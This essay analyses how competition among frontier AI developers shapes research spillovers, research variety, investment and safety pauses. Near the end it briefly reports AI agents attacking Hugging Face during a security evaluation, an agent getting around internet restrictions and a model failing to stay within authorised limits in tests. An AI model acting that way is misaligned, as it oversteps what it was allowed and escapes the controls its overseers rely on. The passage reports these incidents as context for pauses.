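A non-compete clause bars employees from joining a rival for a set period after they leave. California, where most of the American frontier developers have their main research offices, doesn't enforce such clauses against ordinary employees. Britain can enforce them, and *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year. Within a year, much of what a researcher knows can become public or go out of date.

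The economists Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei used changes in American states' laws between 1991 and 2014 to test whether enforcing noncompete agreements helps or harms innovation. Stricter enforcement could encourage research, since a firm benefits more from it if its staff can't take their knowledge to a rival, but it could also slow the spread of ideas. In 2023 they estimated that a typical increase in enforceability cut patenting by 16–19% over the following decade, and they concluded that this was a real loss of innovation, not just a drop in trivial patents. The result supports letting staff move freely between companies, but the study covers many industries, and AI companies keep many of their methods secret instead of patenting them.

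Developers have also published less. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, training compute and data, partly for competitive reasons. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. DeepSeek took less than six months to match o1 after OpenAI announced it, so rivals may work out some ideas before the delayed papers are published.

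AI companies differ in how openly they release model weights. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but Epoch AI notes that Meta later moved towards keeping its next model closed, then said it would eventually offer open versions. Alibaba releases most of its models but keeps its best ones closed. Baidu moved towards openness and released a model's weights, citing DeepSeek's influence.

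Defences against distillation make a model's answers less useful for training another model. Companies can limit how much detail a model shows in its reasoning, or quietly move suspicious users to weaker models, according to Help Net Security. Some measures could also make the product worse for honest customers.

Tighter security can also slow a company's own research. If only one team is allowed to know about a method, other teams may spend months rediscovering it. Secrecy within a large firm can therefore create the same duplicated work that a merger was supposed to remove.

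### Who benefits from an idea

Economists usually measure spillovers by how much one firm's research helps others, but that research can also hurt them by taking their customers. In 2013, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen distinguished the two effects by measuring separately how close American firms were in technology and in the markets they served. Firms that used similar technology but sold different products could learn from each other without competing. They found that the benefits of shared knowledge outweighed the harm to competitors, and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that did the research. In a 2019 update, Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen estimated the ratio at about four to one and found that spillovers were as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s.

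At a ratio of four to one, a firm keeps about a quarter of the value of its research, so it will tend to do too little research. The 2013 study also found that smaller firms produced lower social returns because they tended to work in technological niches where fewer others could use their results. This is mild evidence against expecting many small specialists to supply ideas to the whole field. Frontier AI developers work on similar technology and sell to the same customers, so their ideas should spread easily but also hurt rivals more than in most industries.

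These ratios can't be converted into the spillover rate *s*. Epoch AI cites a figure from the economics literature that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their R&D by 10%. That is a large benefit from research the firm didn't pay for, but it can't be converted into *s* either, because it is measured in money rather than ideas.

A higher spillover rate gives each firm less reason to pay for research, because the firm expects rivals to copy its discoveries. In the example of five labs, if the rate rises from 31% to 60%, each lab knows 52% more ideas when research effort stays the same. Effort would have to fall by 57% at every lab to cancel that gain. If λ is 0.75 and the rate rises from 59% to 88%, each lab knows 35% more, and a fall in effort of about a third would cancel the gain. Copying is therefore more likely to slow progress when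 research has weaker diminishing returns (a higher λ).

Distillation is a worse way to spread ideas than publication, because the company that built the original model can lose customers while the field learns few of that company's methods.

### What spillover rate the evidence implies

The delays in the replication cases imply a rough spillover rate. If every idea reaches rivals after *d* months and companies make discoveries at a steady pace, then at any moment a company can use a fraction 1 − *d*/12 of the ideas its rivals found in the past year.

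| Delay before rivals can use an idea | *s* if all ideas spread | *s* if half of them spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 83% | 42% |
| 4 months, as with o1 and R1 | 67% | 33% |
| 7 months, as with AlphaFold 2 | 42% | 21% |

If most ideas spread as quickly as reasoning did, AI developers easily pass the 31% threshold, and each firm loses little when researchers are divided among them. But o1 and AlphaFold 2 are among the most visible results in the field, so they may not be typical. Mertens and colleagues measured lasting differences in efficiency between developers, which suggests that many smaller methods stay inside the companies that found them.

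None of this evidence measures *s* directly, but it suggests that *s* is high for announced breakthroughs that rivals are equipped to reproduce and lower for everything else. The average could be above or below the 31% threshold, which rises if the labs' discoveries overlap.

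## Whether more companies means more research directions

Dividing researchers among firms helps most when the firms pursue different approaches. A single company with four unrelated projects has more research directions than ten companies that all follow the same approach. The Herfindahl index can also measure how concentrated research is, if each approach's share of research replaces each firm's share of the market. If nine of ten equal companies follow one approach and the tenth follows another, the index is 90² + 10² = 8,200, equivalent to about 1.2 approaches with equal shares. Adding an eleventh company that copied the nine would slightly lower this equivalent number of approaches.

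The answer also depends on what counts as an approach. Nearly every frontier developer trains a Transformer on a huge body of text and then improves it with reinforcement learning, so in broad terms they share roughly one approach. But they choose their own data, network designs and training tasks, and the large differences in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between developers suggest that these choices matter.

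### "More companies than ideas"

Ilya Sutskever told Patel in a November 2025 interview that scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, leaving "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

1. From about 2020, developers knew that more compute and data would reliably produce a better model.
2. Companies prefer that kind of investment to open-ended research, because nobody can promise what research will find.
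3. They therefore all adopted the same approach, and new companies added little variety.
4. That approach will eventually stall, so AI needs ideas that most companies aren't pursuing.

Sutskever's own company raises money on the promise of doing something different, so he has an interest in this conclusion.

Increasing training compute reliably lowered a model's loss along a smooth curve, but it was a less reliable way to build the best product. Despite its expensive training run, GPT-4.5 ranked slightly below the small reasoning model o1-mini on Ho and colleagues' capability scale.

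That comparison also weakens the claim that companies avoid open-ended research. OpenAI was among the companies that scaled most aggressively, but it was also looking for new ideas, and it developed its reasoning models during what Sutskever calls the age of scaling (2020 to 2025).

The evidence that companies share an approach is better. Patel remarked on how similar different companies' models are, and Sutskever attributed this to pre-training, since everyone trains on much the same data. He said differences appear only in the later reinforcement learning, where each company designs its own tasks. But similar models are only indirect evidence of similar research, because a company's failed and unfinished projects can't be seen in its products.

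There is little sign so far that the shared approach has stalled. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 24 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by another 24 in the 15 months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the later gain may have come from methods that developers keep secret, so it doesn't prove that the shared approach was enough on its own. The gain is also consistent with Sutskever's view that current methods would keep improving for a while before they stalled. He thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

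Companies can also have good reasons to converge, since variety matters most before anyone knows which approach is best. When OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, its rivals were right to build them. Sutskever expects the same to happen after the next breakthrough, because other companies will learn from its release that something different is possible, even if they can't see how it works.

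### Why rivals choose the same approach

A company that scales up a known method can roughly forecast the results. If they are disappointing, its rivals' results probably will be too. A company that fails with a method no one else is trying will fall behind, so a cautious manager may prefer the common method even when the alternative has a fair chance of being better.

Shared benchmarks also push companies in the same direction. Sutskever said companies have whole teams creating tasks for reinforcement learning, and that they probably base these tasks, perhaps unintentionally, on the tests they want a new model to do well on. He thinks this could partly explain why models do better on tests than in ordinary work. If every company reports results on the same tests, they will all train for similar skills.

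Companies also share people and investors. 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) describes a study by the venture firm Leonis Capital of 119 neolabs and 284 of their founders. Many American founders had worked at Google, OpenAI or Meta, and many European ones at DeepMind, while Chinese founders more often came through universities. Nvidia holds shares in 34 of the 119 neolabs, more than any venture fund.

These links don't necessarily make the new companies alike. Leonis argues that researchers leave when they think an idea deserves more compute than their employer gives it. People who leave for that reason disagree with their employer, so their CVs are a poor guide to what they will try. Nvidia gains from methods that need many chips, but it has invested in Flapping Airplanes, a neolab that wants to train and run models with less data and computing power, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*.

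### When competition makes research more alike

In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) modelled two firms in a race where society benefits only from the best result, the winner takes the whole reward, and unusual projects cost more. They found that the firms choose more similar projects than would be best for society.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100. The standard approach has a 50% chance of working, and an alternative has an independent 30% chance. Labs that use the same approach succeed or fail together, and if both labs succeed, each is equally likely to finish first.

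| What the two labs do | Chance that someone succeeds | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the standard approach | 50% | 25 each |
| One switches to the alternative | 65% | 22.5 for the lab that switches, 42.5 for the other |

A single owner of both labs would try both approaches, because that raises the total reward from 50 to 65. Separate labs would both stay with the standard approach, because a lab that switched would lose 2.5. Its rival would gain 17.5, because it would face less competition when the standard approach worked.

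If the alternative had more than a one-in-three chance of working, a lab would switch without encouragement. Rivals neglect an approach when it is worse than the usual one but still worth trying. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, too, firms would choose projects as different as possible if unusual projects cost no more. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986) analysed a similar race in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* and found that neither firms nor society preferred similar projects for their own sake.

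Adding a third lab changes the result. If all three use the standard approach, each expects 16.7, but a lab that switches expects 20, so one lab switches because crowding has made the standard approach less rewarding. In this example, one owner tries both approaches, two rivals try only one, and three rivals try both. Dasgupta and Maskin kept the number of firms at two and compared rivals with an ideal planner, so their result doesn't imply that more firms make research less varied.

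Competition can also make research too cautious or too ambitious. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) identifies two distortions. Firms race towards easy inventions that are worth less, but they also work on hard inventions when they can keep a larger share of the value.

Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, showed how the number of rivals affects the race towards easy projects. In their example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug treatment 6, but each loses half its value once the other exists. Inventing the vaccine first gives a total value of 10 + 3 = 13, compared with 6 + 5 = 11 for inventing the drug first.

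Suppose one lab's work has a 10% chance a year of producing the vaccine and a 20% chance of producing the drug. The expected immediate reward is 1.0 a year for the vaccine and 1.2 for the drug. In the model, the extra incentive to race towards the drug is

(number of labs − 1) × (1.2 − 1.0)

This comes to 0.2 with two labs and 0.8 with five. At a 5% discount rate, two labs would both be content to work on the vaccine first. With five labs, each would do better by switching to the drug, even though the vaccine should still come first. A lab with many rivals has little chance of winning the later prize, so it cares more about being first to invent something.

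Bryan and colleagues then used data on drug companies from the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic. They estimated that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines if a planner had chosen the projects to maximise the benefit to society. Most of that gap arose because companies capture only part of a vaccine's social value. The 10.2% that remained when the researchers assumed companies captured all of that value came from racing.

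In AI, the quick project might be adding reinforcement-learning tasks to an existing model, and the slow one might be developing a new way for models to learn. When leads last only weeks, companies have more reason to choose the quick project. Better conventional models also make the new method less profitable at first, because it has to beat them. The comparison is loose, since nobody knows whether the slow project would work or how much it would be worth.

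Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) found that firms in competitive markets put too many resources into the most rewarding research areas and take on good problems too soon. A rush of new AI companies could therefore mean more people working on whatever looks most profitable.

In other models, having more firms either increases the variety of research or makes no difference. In the model in *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016), a merger reduces both duplicated research and the variety of projects, while more intense competition between firms increases variety and reduces duplication.

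*The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) assumes that each firm can run several projects and that firms with equally good products cut prices until none makes a profit. Under these assumptions, the industry runs the same set of projects regardless of the number of firms. This is because an extra project adds to a firm's profit only if it succeeds and every other project fails, whether those projects belong to the firm or to its rivals.

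Farrell later showed that this result doesn't hold in a cartel, or in a market where several successful firms can all earn profits. AI seems closer to the second case, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell large amounts while trading the lead. Farrell also found that firms can spread over too many approaches when each tries to claim a research path before its rivals do. Economic theory alone therefore can't show whether another AI company would add variety.

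### Whether one owner would really try more approaches

In these models, a single owner diversifies because it keeps the whole benefit. In real companies, managers also have to approve unusual projects. If three managers must each approve a project and each has a 70% chance of saying yes, only 34% of such projects go ahead. Farrell identified conditions under which companies with more layers of approval invest in fewer projects.

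After leaving Meta, Yann LeCun founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which probably added a well-funded research direction. He favours world models, which learn to simulate the physical world instead of predicting text. Verdict cites reports that he couldn't pursue them properly at Meta, which was focused on language models. Meta had enough chips to pursue both. AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026, according to Ámbito.

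### The variety of published AI research

In 2020, Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos analysed the text of AI preprints to measure how widely they were spread across topics. They found that the variety of topics had stagnated in recent years. Papers involving private companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic ones and were more influential. Company researchers also tended to specialise in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute.

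This supports Sutskever's complaint, although it describes the field when GPT-3 came out. A narrow range of topics isn't the same as a narrow range of approaches. Two papers on language models may propose different ways to build them, and papers on medicine and robotics may use the same network. Companies' research might also have been narrower because they were quicker to drop methods that didn't work. Repeating the study today would reveal less about frontier developers, because they now publish less of their work.

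If universities do explore more topics, a new company's effect on the range of research depends on where its researchers come from. A neolab that hires from OpenAI may free people to try something different, but one that hires from universities may take them out of the most varied part of the field. Mint reported in January 2026 that Flapping Airplanes was recruiting people who would normally have started a PhD or joined a trading firm. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford professor who has his own neolab, said turnover in academia was the highest he had seen in a decade of teaching.

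### What the neolabs are trying

The neolabs are the most direct test of whether new companies bring new directions. Estimates of their number vary widely. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, by the investment firm Radical Ventures, counts more than 40, which raised $40 billion over three years. Leonis's 119 companies have raised $94.3 billion since 2024, but they include makers of robots and defence systems, as well as Mistral, a French company that already earns about $400 million a year.

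The neolabs' stated aims differ in how far they depart from the standard approach.

| Neolab | Stated direction |
|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Models that generalise from experience as reliably as people do |
| AMI Labs | Models that understand the physical world |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning from a system's own experience |
| Flapping Airplanes | Training and running models with less data and compute |
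| Inception | Text and code from diffusion models, which gradually refine a rough draft |
| Reflection AI | An open-source model |
| Periodic Labs | AI that automates scientific research |
| Humans& | AI that helps people collaborate |

The first five companies propose to change how models learn or produce answers, while the last three mainly have different goals and might reach them with ordinary methods. Even the first five may be less distinctive than they look, since every frontier developer already uses reinforcement learning and wants to use less compute. SSI keeps its method secret, so outsiders can't tell how unusual it is.

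The neolabs' funding also looks small compared with the frontier developers' budgets. The $23 billion raised by the 29 neolabs would cover about seven months of Anthropic's compute spending at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. If spending determines how much weight each approach gets, the industry is still close to having a single approach.

### What the neolabs have produced

*The Economist* found that fewer than 35% of the 29 neolabs had released something commercial and that slightly more than half had published code, often as research demonstrations. Only 16 of Leonis's 119 companies had disclosed any revenue. Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion in its latest round without a product on sale. SSI had raised $3 billion at the time of Sutskever's interview and has now raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia.

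Thinking Machines has released more than most. Its first product, Tinker, helps customers adapt existing models. The company reportedly trained its Inkling model partly using other companies' models. Both are useful, but they look more like work within the common approach than a departure from it.

No neolab's model was at the top of the main rankings in November 2026. That is weak evidence against the neolabs, because most are only a few years old and some don't intend to release early versions. OpenAI released GPT-3 more than four years after its founding. A better sign of success would be frontier developers adopting a method a neolab invented, but the counts of products and code don't measure this.

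The amounts neolabs raise aren't good evidence of progress either. A biotechnology company has to pass successive stages of clinical trials, and investors can revalue it after each one. Leonis points out that neolabs have no comparable milestones, so investors look at who founded the company, who has joined and how eager other investors are. Ashu Garg, a partner at the investment firm Foundation Capital, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the vast majority of neolabs would end up with something only incrementally better than what already exists.

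Startups also have difficulty keeping people. Founders of both Thinking Machines and SSI have left for larger companies. Three of the five co-founders of H Company, a French startup that raised $220 million, left over what they called operational differences. A departure doesn't always end a research direction, and SSI kept its approach after one of its co-founders moved to Meta. But if the founder who leaves was the main person who believed in an idea, the larger company may gain a good researcher while nobody continues the idea.

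Flapping Airplanes tries to avoid these bidding wars by hiring people who aren't famous yet. It had 11 employees in January, including an 18-year-old high-school student. People with less experience at large labs may be less attached to the usual methods, though they may also repeat experiments those labs have already run.

### Where the major methods began

The Transformer came from Google, and scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI. These three successes don't show that a company's size itself helps, because large companies may have employed more of the ablest researchers. If large AI companies employed 80% of those researchers and size made no difference, all three methods would still come from those companies 51% of the time.

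When OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, it was four years old and had not yet sold access to its models, although Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it the year before. It was more like a neolab than like the OpenAI of 2026. Earlier still, AlexNet came from three researchers at the University of Toronto, including Sutskever. These four breakthroughs came from a university, a large technology company, a young research company, and the same company after it had grown.

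The later careers of the Transformer's inventors offer a rough test of whether talent is enough. All eight eventually left Google, and several founded AI companies. Leonis lists two of these, Adept and Character, among the neolabs whose teams kept their value even though the companies couldn't continue independently. None of the inventors' companies has produced another idea as influential as the Transformer. This might mean that Google's resources mattered, but very few researchers have even one idea that influential in a career.

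Talented researchers are still leaving the large companies. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has raised $1.2 billion for a startup called Discovery Loop, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. If neolabs come to employ a large share of the best researchers and still produce few important methods, the argument that size helps will be much stronger.

The number of companies may matter more for backing ideas than for having them. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year. Without OpenAI, Google might have scaled up the design just as quickly, or it might have gone on using it mainly for translation and search. With a second company, the decision to scale it up didn't depend on one group of managers.

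## How competition changes what firms invest and when they hold back

In most of the examples so far, firms divide a fixed amount of compute and a fixed number of researchers. But firms choose how much compute to buy and how many researchers to hire, and their rivals influence both decisions. If competing labs duplicate a third of their research but together spend twice as much as a single lab would, they may still make faster progress. Competition also affects how much a firm would lose by stopping when a model turns out to be dangerous.

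### What an established firm stands to gain

Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that progress depends on large firms with some control over their markets. If anyone can copy a new product immediately, nobody can recover the cost of developing it. Some protection from rivals also lets a firm plan years ahead. He thought that small firms were often less efficient and less able to judge new possibilities. His evidence was mostly historical. He wrote that the goods workers bought had become affordable at least as fast after the rise of big business as before it, and that the greatest improvements came from large companies (reprinted in Caplan, *The Quotable Schumpeter*). He granted that nobody could test the claim by experiment. New products also constantly threatened the large firms he described, so his argument supports temporary market power better than permanent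 monopoly.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what different firms gain from the same invention. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year from its current AI model and would earn 120 from a better one that makes the old one obsolete. The monopolist would gain only 20, because the new model replaces its own sales. A newcomer with no existing sales would gain all 120. If development costs the equivalent of 50 a year, only the newcomer would go ahead. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

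A monopolist's existing profits do less to discourage major inventions. If a new model would earn 1,000, a monopolist replacing a model that earns 100 would gain 900 and a newcomer would gain 1,000, so both have good reason to build it. A secure monopolist would be most tempted to skip small improvements, like the ones AI developers use to overtake each other.

But Arrow's monopolist faces no possible entrants. Arrow counted a firm with a temporary lead, in a market that others can still enter, as closer to competition, and by that standard no frontier developer is a monopolist. Google probably faces the clearest replacement effect, because an AI answer can replace a search page that carries ads.

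Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that an established firm may have more to lose from a newcomer than the newcomer has to gain. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006), Gilbert explains the argument as a bidding contest for a patent, supposing that the monopolist's old model can still compete with the new one.

| | Monopolist | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Earns if it wins the patent | 120 | 60 |
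| Earns if the other wins | 30 | 0 |
| Most it would pay to win | 90 | 60 |

The monopolist now compares the 120 it would earn with both models to the 30 it would earn competing with the newcomer, instead of to the 100 it earns today. It can outbid the newcomer because the two firms would earn only 90 in total if they competed.

This result depends on the strong assumptions that the highest bidder is almost certain to win and that the patent blocks every other way into the market. Reinganum replied in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) that research is uncertain. The monopolist keeps earning 100 a year until someone has the new model, and faster research ends that income sooner. The monopolist therefore invests less than its challenger when the invention would make the old product obsolete. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting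 and the persistence of monopoly"*, added that if firms can sell patents, the more efficient researcher wins the race and can sell the result. In AI, a large developer can try to buy a neolab, as Meta tried to buy Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence.

No single patent protects the AI frontier, so a leading developer can't shut out its rivals by winning one race. But Gilbert and Newbery's comparison still applies, because a developer that stops improving won't keep its present income for long.

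Arrow's example was also about making an existing product more cheaply. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have the stronger incentive to invent a better product, because it can sell the old and new versions to different customers. AI developers do something similar when they sell a large model alongside smaller, cheaper ones.

### The inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) studied 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. It measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. It measured competition by profit margins after subtracting the cost of capital, since strong competition should keep margins low.

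Innovation was highest in industries with middling margins, peaking at about 5% of sales in the study's preferred estimates. The fitted curve implies about 36% fewer weighted patents at a margin of 10% than at the peak, and about 44% fewer at a margin of zero. To check that competition was the cause, the study used changes that governments had imposed, such as privatisations and the European single market, and found a similar curve. Using research spending instead of patents also gave a curve of the same shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result wasn't statistically significant.

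In this explanation, each industry has two firms. When they are level, strong price competition leaves both with little profit, so each has a good reason to pull ahead. When one has fallen behind, catching up would give it an equal share of the market, and strong competition makes that share less profitable. More competition therefore makes level firms try harder to pull ahead and lagging firms try less hard to catch up.

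The table applies the model to invented numbers. A leader keeps half the industry's sales as profit. Even without research, a lagging firm catches up by copying at a rate of 0.3 times a year.

| Competition between level firms | Advances a year from each level firm | Advances a year from a lagging firm's research | Share of time firms are level | Total advances a year, including copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
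| None | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.785 |
| Moderate | 0.62 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.804 |
| Full | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.790 |

When competition is weak, firms are level with each other more of the time, so extra competition mostly makes them try harder. When competition is strong, one firm is usually behind, and extra competition mostly discourages that firm. The total hardly changes in this example, so an inverted U doesn't necessarily mean that competition matters much.

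Later studies have weakened the finding. *Innovation and competition* used the same data and found a break in the early 1980s, when the United States created a new court for patent appeals. More competition went with more innovation before the break, but there was no relationship afterwards. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. Hashmi suggested that the results might differ because firms in British industries were more evenly matched, though he noted that differences in the data could also be the reason. Gelman (2025), in *Reanalysis of "Competition and Innovation"*, raised further concerns about the original paper. One weakness is that the paper fits a single curve to all 17 industries and lets only its height vary.

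### Where frontier AI would sit

Frontier AI is hard to place on the curve because its profit margin depends on whether research is counted as a cost. Suppose a developer has sales of 100 and spends 40 on running its models and 80 on research. Its margin is 60% before research and −20% after it. The first figure would make it look like a monopolist, while the second is below the zero margin expected under perfect competition. Both are far from the median margin of about 5% in the British industries.

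The explanation for the curve helps show where the leading AI developers sit on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close to level, so more competition should make them try harder. In the model, faster copying keeps firms level for more of the time and moves the peak towards stronger competition. Both points suggest that the leading developers are on the rising side of the curve.

A price war could make catching up less worthwhile for developers further behind, such as Chinese firms and neolabs that sell similar products. Other models of research races also predict that firms compete hardest when they are close, and that a firm may give up if it falls too far behind. But Gilbert notes that a leader can sometimes rely on what it already knows while its followers work harder to close the gap.

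The British study also measures how hard firms compete rather than how many there are. Two firms that constantly undercut each other can have lower margins than five that don't. If two frontier developers merged, researchers could say little about the effect on innovation until they knew how the merger changed prices and profits.

### Who would have paid for the chips

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). *Fortune* reported in July that Amazon had since raised its plan to about $220 billion. These totals overstate spending on frontier AI because they include equipment for cloud customers and the companies' other products.

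Rising demand explains much of the growth in investment, and a single supplier facing the same demand would also have bought more chips. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage grew about 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter of 2026, Clubic reported.

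Rivalry can still push firms to spend more than demand justifies. Suppose a new generation of models costs 60 to develop and raises the whole industry's profit from 100 to 140. A monopolist would not develop it, because it would spend 60 to gain 40. Now suppose two firms share the market equally. The table shows one firm's profit after any development cost.

| | Rival doesn't invest | Rival invests |
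|---|---|---|
| Firm doesn't invest | 50 | 5 |
| Firm invests | 75 | 10 |

Each firm does better by investing, whatever its rival does, so both invest and end up with 10 instead of 50. Together they spend 120 on an advance that a monopolist wouldn't buy for 60. If the new models instead raised the industry's profit to 240, a monopolist would also invest, but would pay for development only once.

It is hard to tell how much of the AI boom fits this pattern. Most of Anthropic's compute spending doesn't go to serving customers, so sales of existing models can't explain all of it directly. But a monopolist that expected large future sales would also pay for research. To separate the effect of rivalry from that of expected sales, economists would have to show that one developer spends more after a rival does, even after accounting for news that affects both. Cockburn and Henderson found only a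 weak link of this kind among drug companies. A similar test for AI would need detailed spending figures that most developers keep private.

A single firm would have had some advantages in raising the money. INET notes that training a model is expensive and running it is comparatively cheap, so a firm with all the customers could spread the training cost over more sales. Its investors also wouldn't worry that a competitor would overtake it in a few weeks. But it could wait for chips to get cheaper without losing customers, and as the only large buyer it could press Nvidia for lower prices.

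A single firm would probably have spent less than competing firms did, and spent it later, but nobody can say how much less. The effect on progress could be smaller than the effect on spending, because extra bidding only raises the price of chips while their supply is fixed. High prices do also encourage manufacturers to expand. If rivalry had doubled the compute available to each developer, the gain would equal about six months of growth at the recent fourfold yearly rate. This would be a one-time gain unless rivalry also kept compute or research growing faster year after year.

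### Bigger firms or a research commons

Jamison cites unnamed merger studies as evidence that large firms don't reduce innovation. Some studies find that research spending falls as a share of sales after a merger, but he says this is largely because sales rise. Others find that start-ups file fewer patents after larger companies buy them, but he says some start-ups patent heavily to attract a buyer and have less reason to do so afterwards. Studies of large technology companies find that other inventors often use and cite the acquired technology more after the purchase. He concludes that regulators who want to block a merger should have to prove it would do harm.

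Jamison's point about patents is good, because a fall in patent counts, a common measure of innovation, can reflect a change in filing habits rather than less innovation. The rest of his evidence is weaker. If sales rise and research spending stays the same, the merger hasn't increased research. Citations might rise because a famous owner makes a technology better known. Jamison also says that the fall in research after drug mergers disappears once studies account for why the firms chose to merge. But firms choose mergers that suit them, so the results of those mergers may not apply to AI developers that merge for other reasons.

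Gilbert's survey of the wider evidence is more mixed. Cheaper production methods are worth more to large firms because those firms apply them to more output. For example, a method that cut compute costs by 10% would have saved Anthropic about $900 million in the first half of 2026, while it would save Z.ai about $22 million on a year's research and development compute. For new products, however, Gilbert found little evidence that monopoly helps and some evidence that competition does. Frontier AI involves both kinds of innovation, since a better training method can make an existing model cheaper or a new one more capable.

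Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that people shouldn't have to join one of a few secretive companies to work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons, funded with public and philanthropic money, that would give scientists from many institutions access to large amounts of compute and the best models. He expects the commons to have less money than the largest companies, and thinks this could push researchers towards designs those companies overlook.

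Konwinski's main example is the internet. Its inventors kept the basic protocols open, so companies could build new products without asking permission. The comparison supports open access to finished AI models better than it supports spreading frontier research over many groups, because copying a protocol costs almost nothing, while by his account a new frontier model costs billions of dollars. A commons that had to divide its compute among many teams might be unable to train a frontier model.

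Konwinski's proposal is closer to Arrow's conclusion than to ordinary competition between firms. Arrow thought that even competitive markets would pay for too little research, partly because an inventor can't charge everyone who benefits. He wanted governments and other non-profit bodies to fund more of it, and suggested that individual researchers could rent the equipment they needed. A commons like this wouldn't lose sales when its discoveries replaced an old product, and it would have no reason to hide those discoveries from rivals. But someone would have to decide which researchers got the compute without prices or profits as a guide.

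### Stopping while rivals keep going

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The race models in Gilbert's survey may explain why a lead matters. He compares a firm that is far enough ahead to the leading boat in a sailing race, which only has to stop the others from passing. A developer whose lead may last seven weeks has much less room to slow down.

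Even so, developers did stop some of their work that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then put a two-week pause on the reinforcement-learning training it used to prepare models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks.

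OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, covering other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

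These cases show that rivalry doesn't prevent every pause, but a short pause sets a developer back only slightly. At the recent pace of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two weeks of progress is about 0.7 points, and OpenAI stopped only part of its work in August. A full six-month pause would set a developer back nearly 10 points, more than the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models in early 2026.

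OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Claude Fable 5.2 then took the lead from GPT-6 Astra on 9 November. The pause may have helped Anthropic, but the timing alone doesn't show that it hurt OpenAI, because Astra had led for more than nine weeks since its first release, longer than the recent median lead.

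In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for developers to slow down together. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed the frontier needed pacing and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and said Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns. An accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

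The economics of cartels helps explain why an agreement on pace is harder to reach than one on evaluators. Suppose *n* equal firms each earn 1/*n* of the industry's profit each period while all hold back. A firm that secretly breaks the agreement takes the whole profit for one period, then cooperation collapses and no firm earns anything. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile only if each firm values a dollar of next period's profit at 1 − 1/*n* dollars or more today. That minimum is 50 cents with two firms and 80 cents with five, so agreements are easier to keep with fewer firms.

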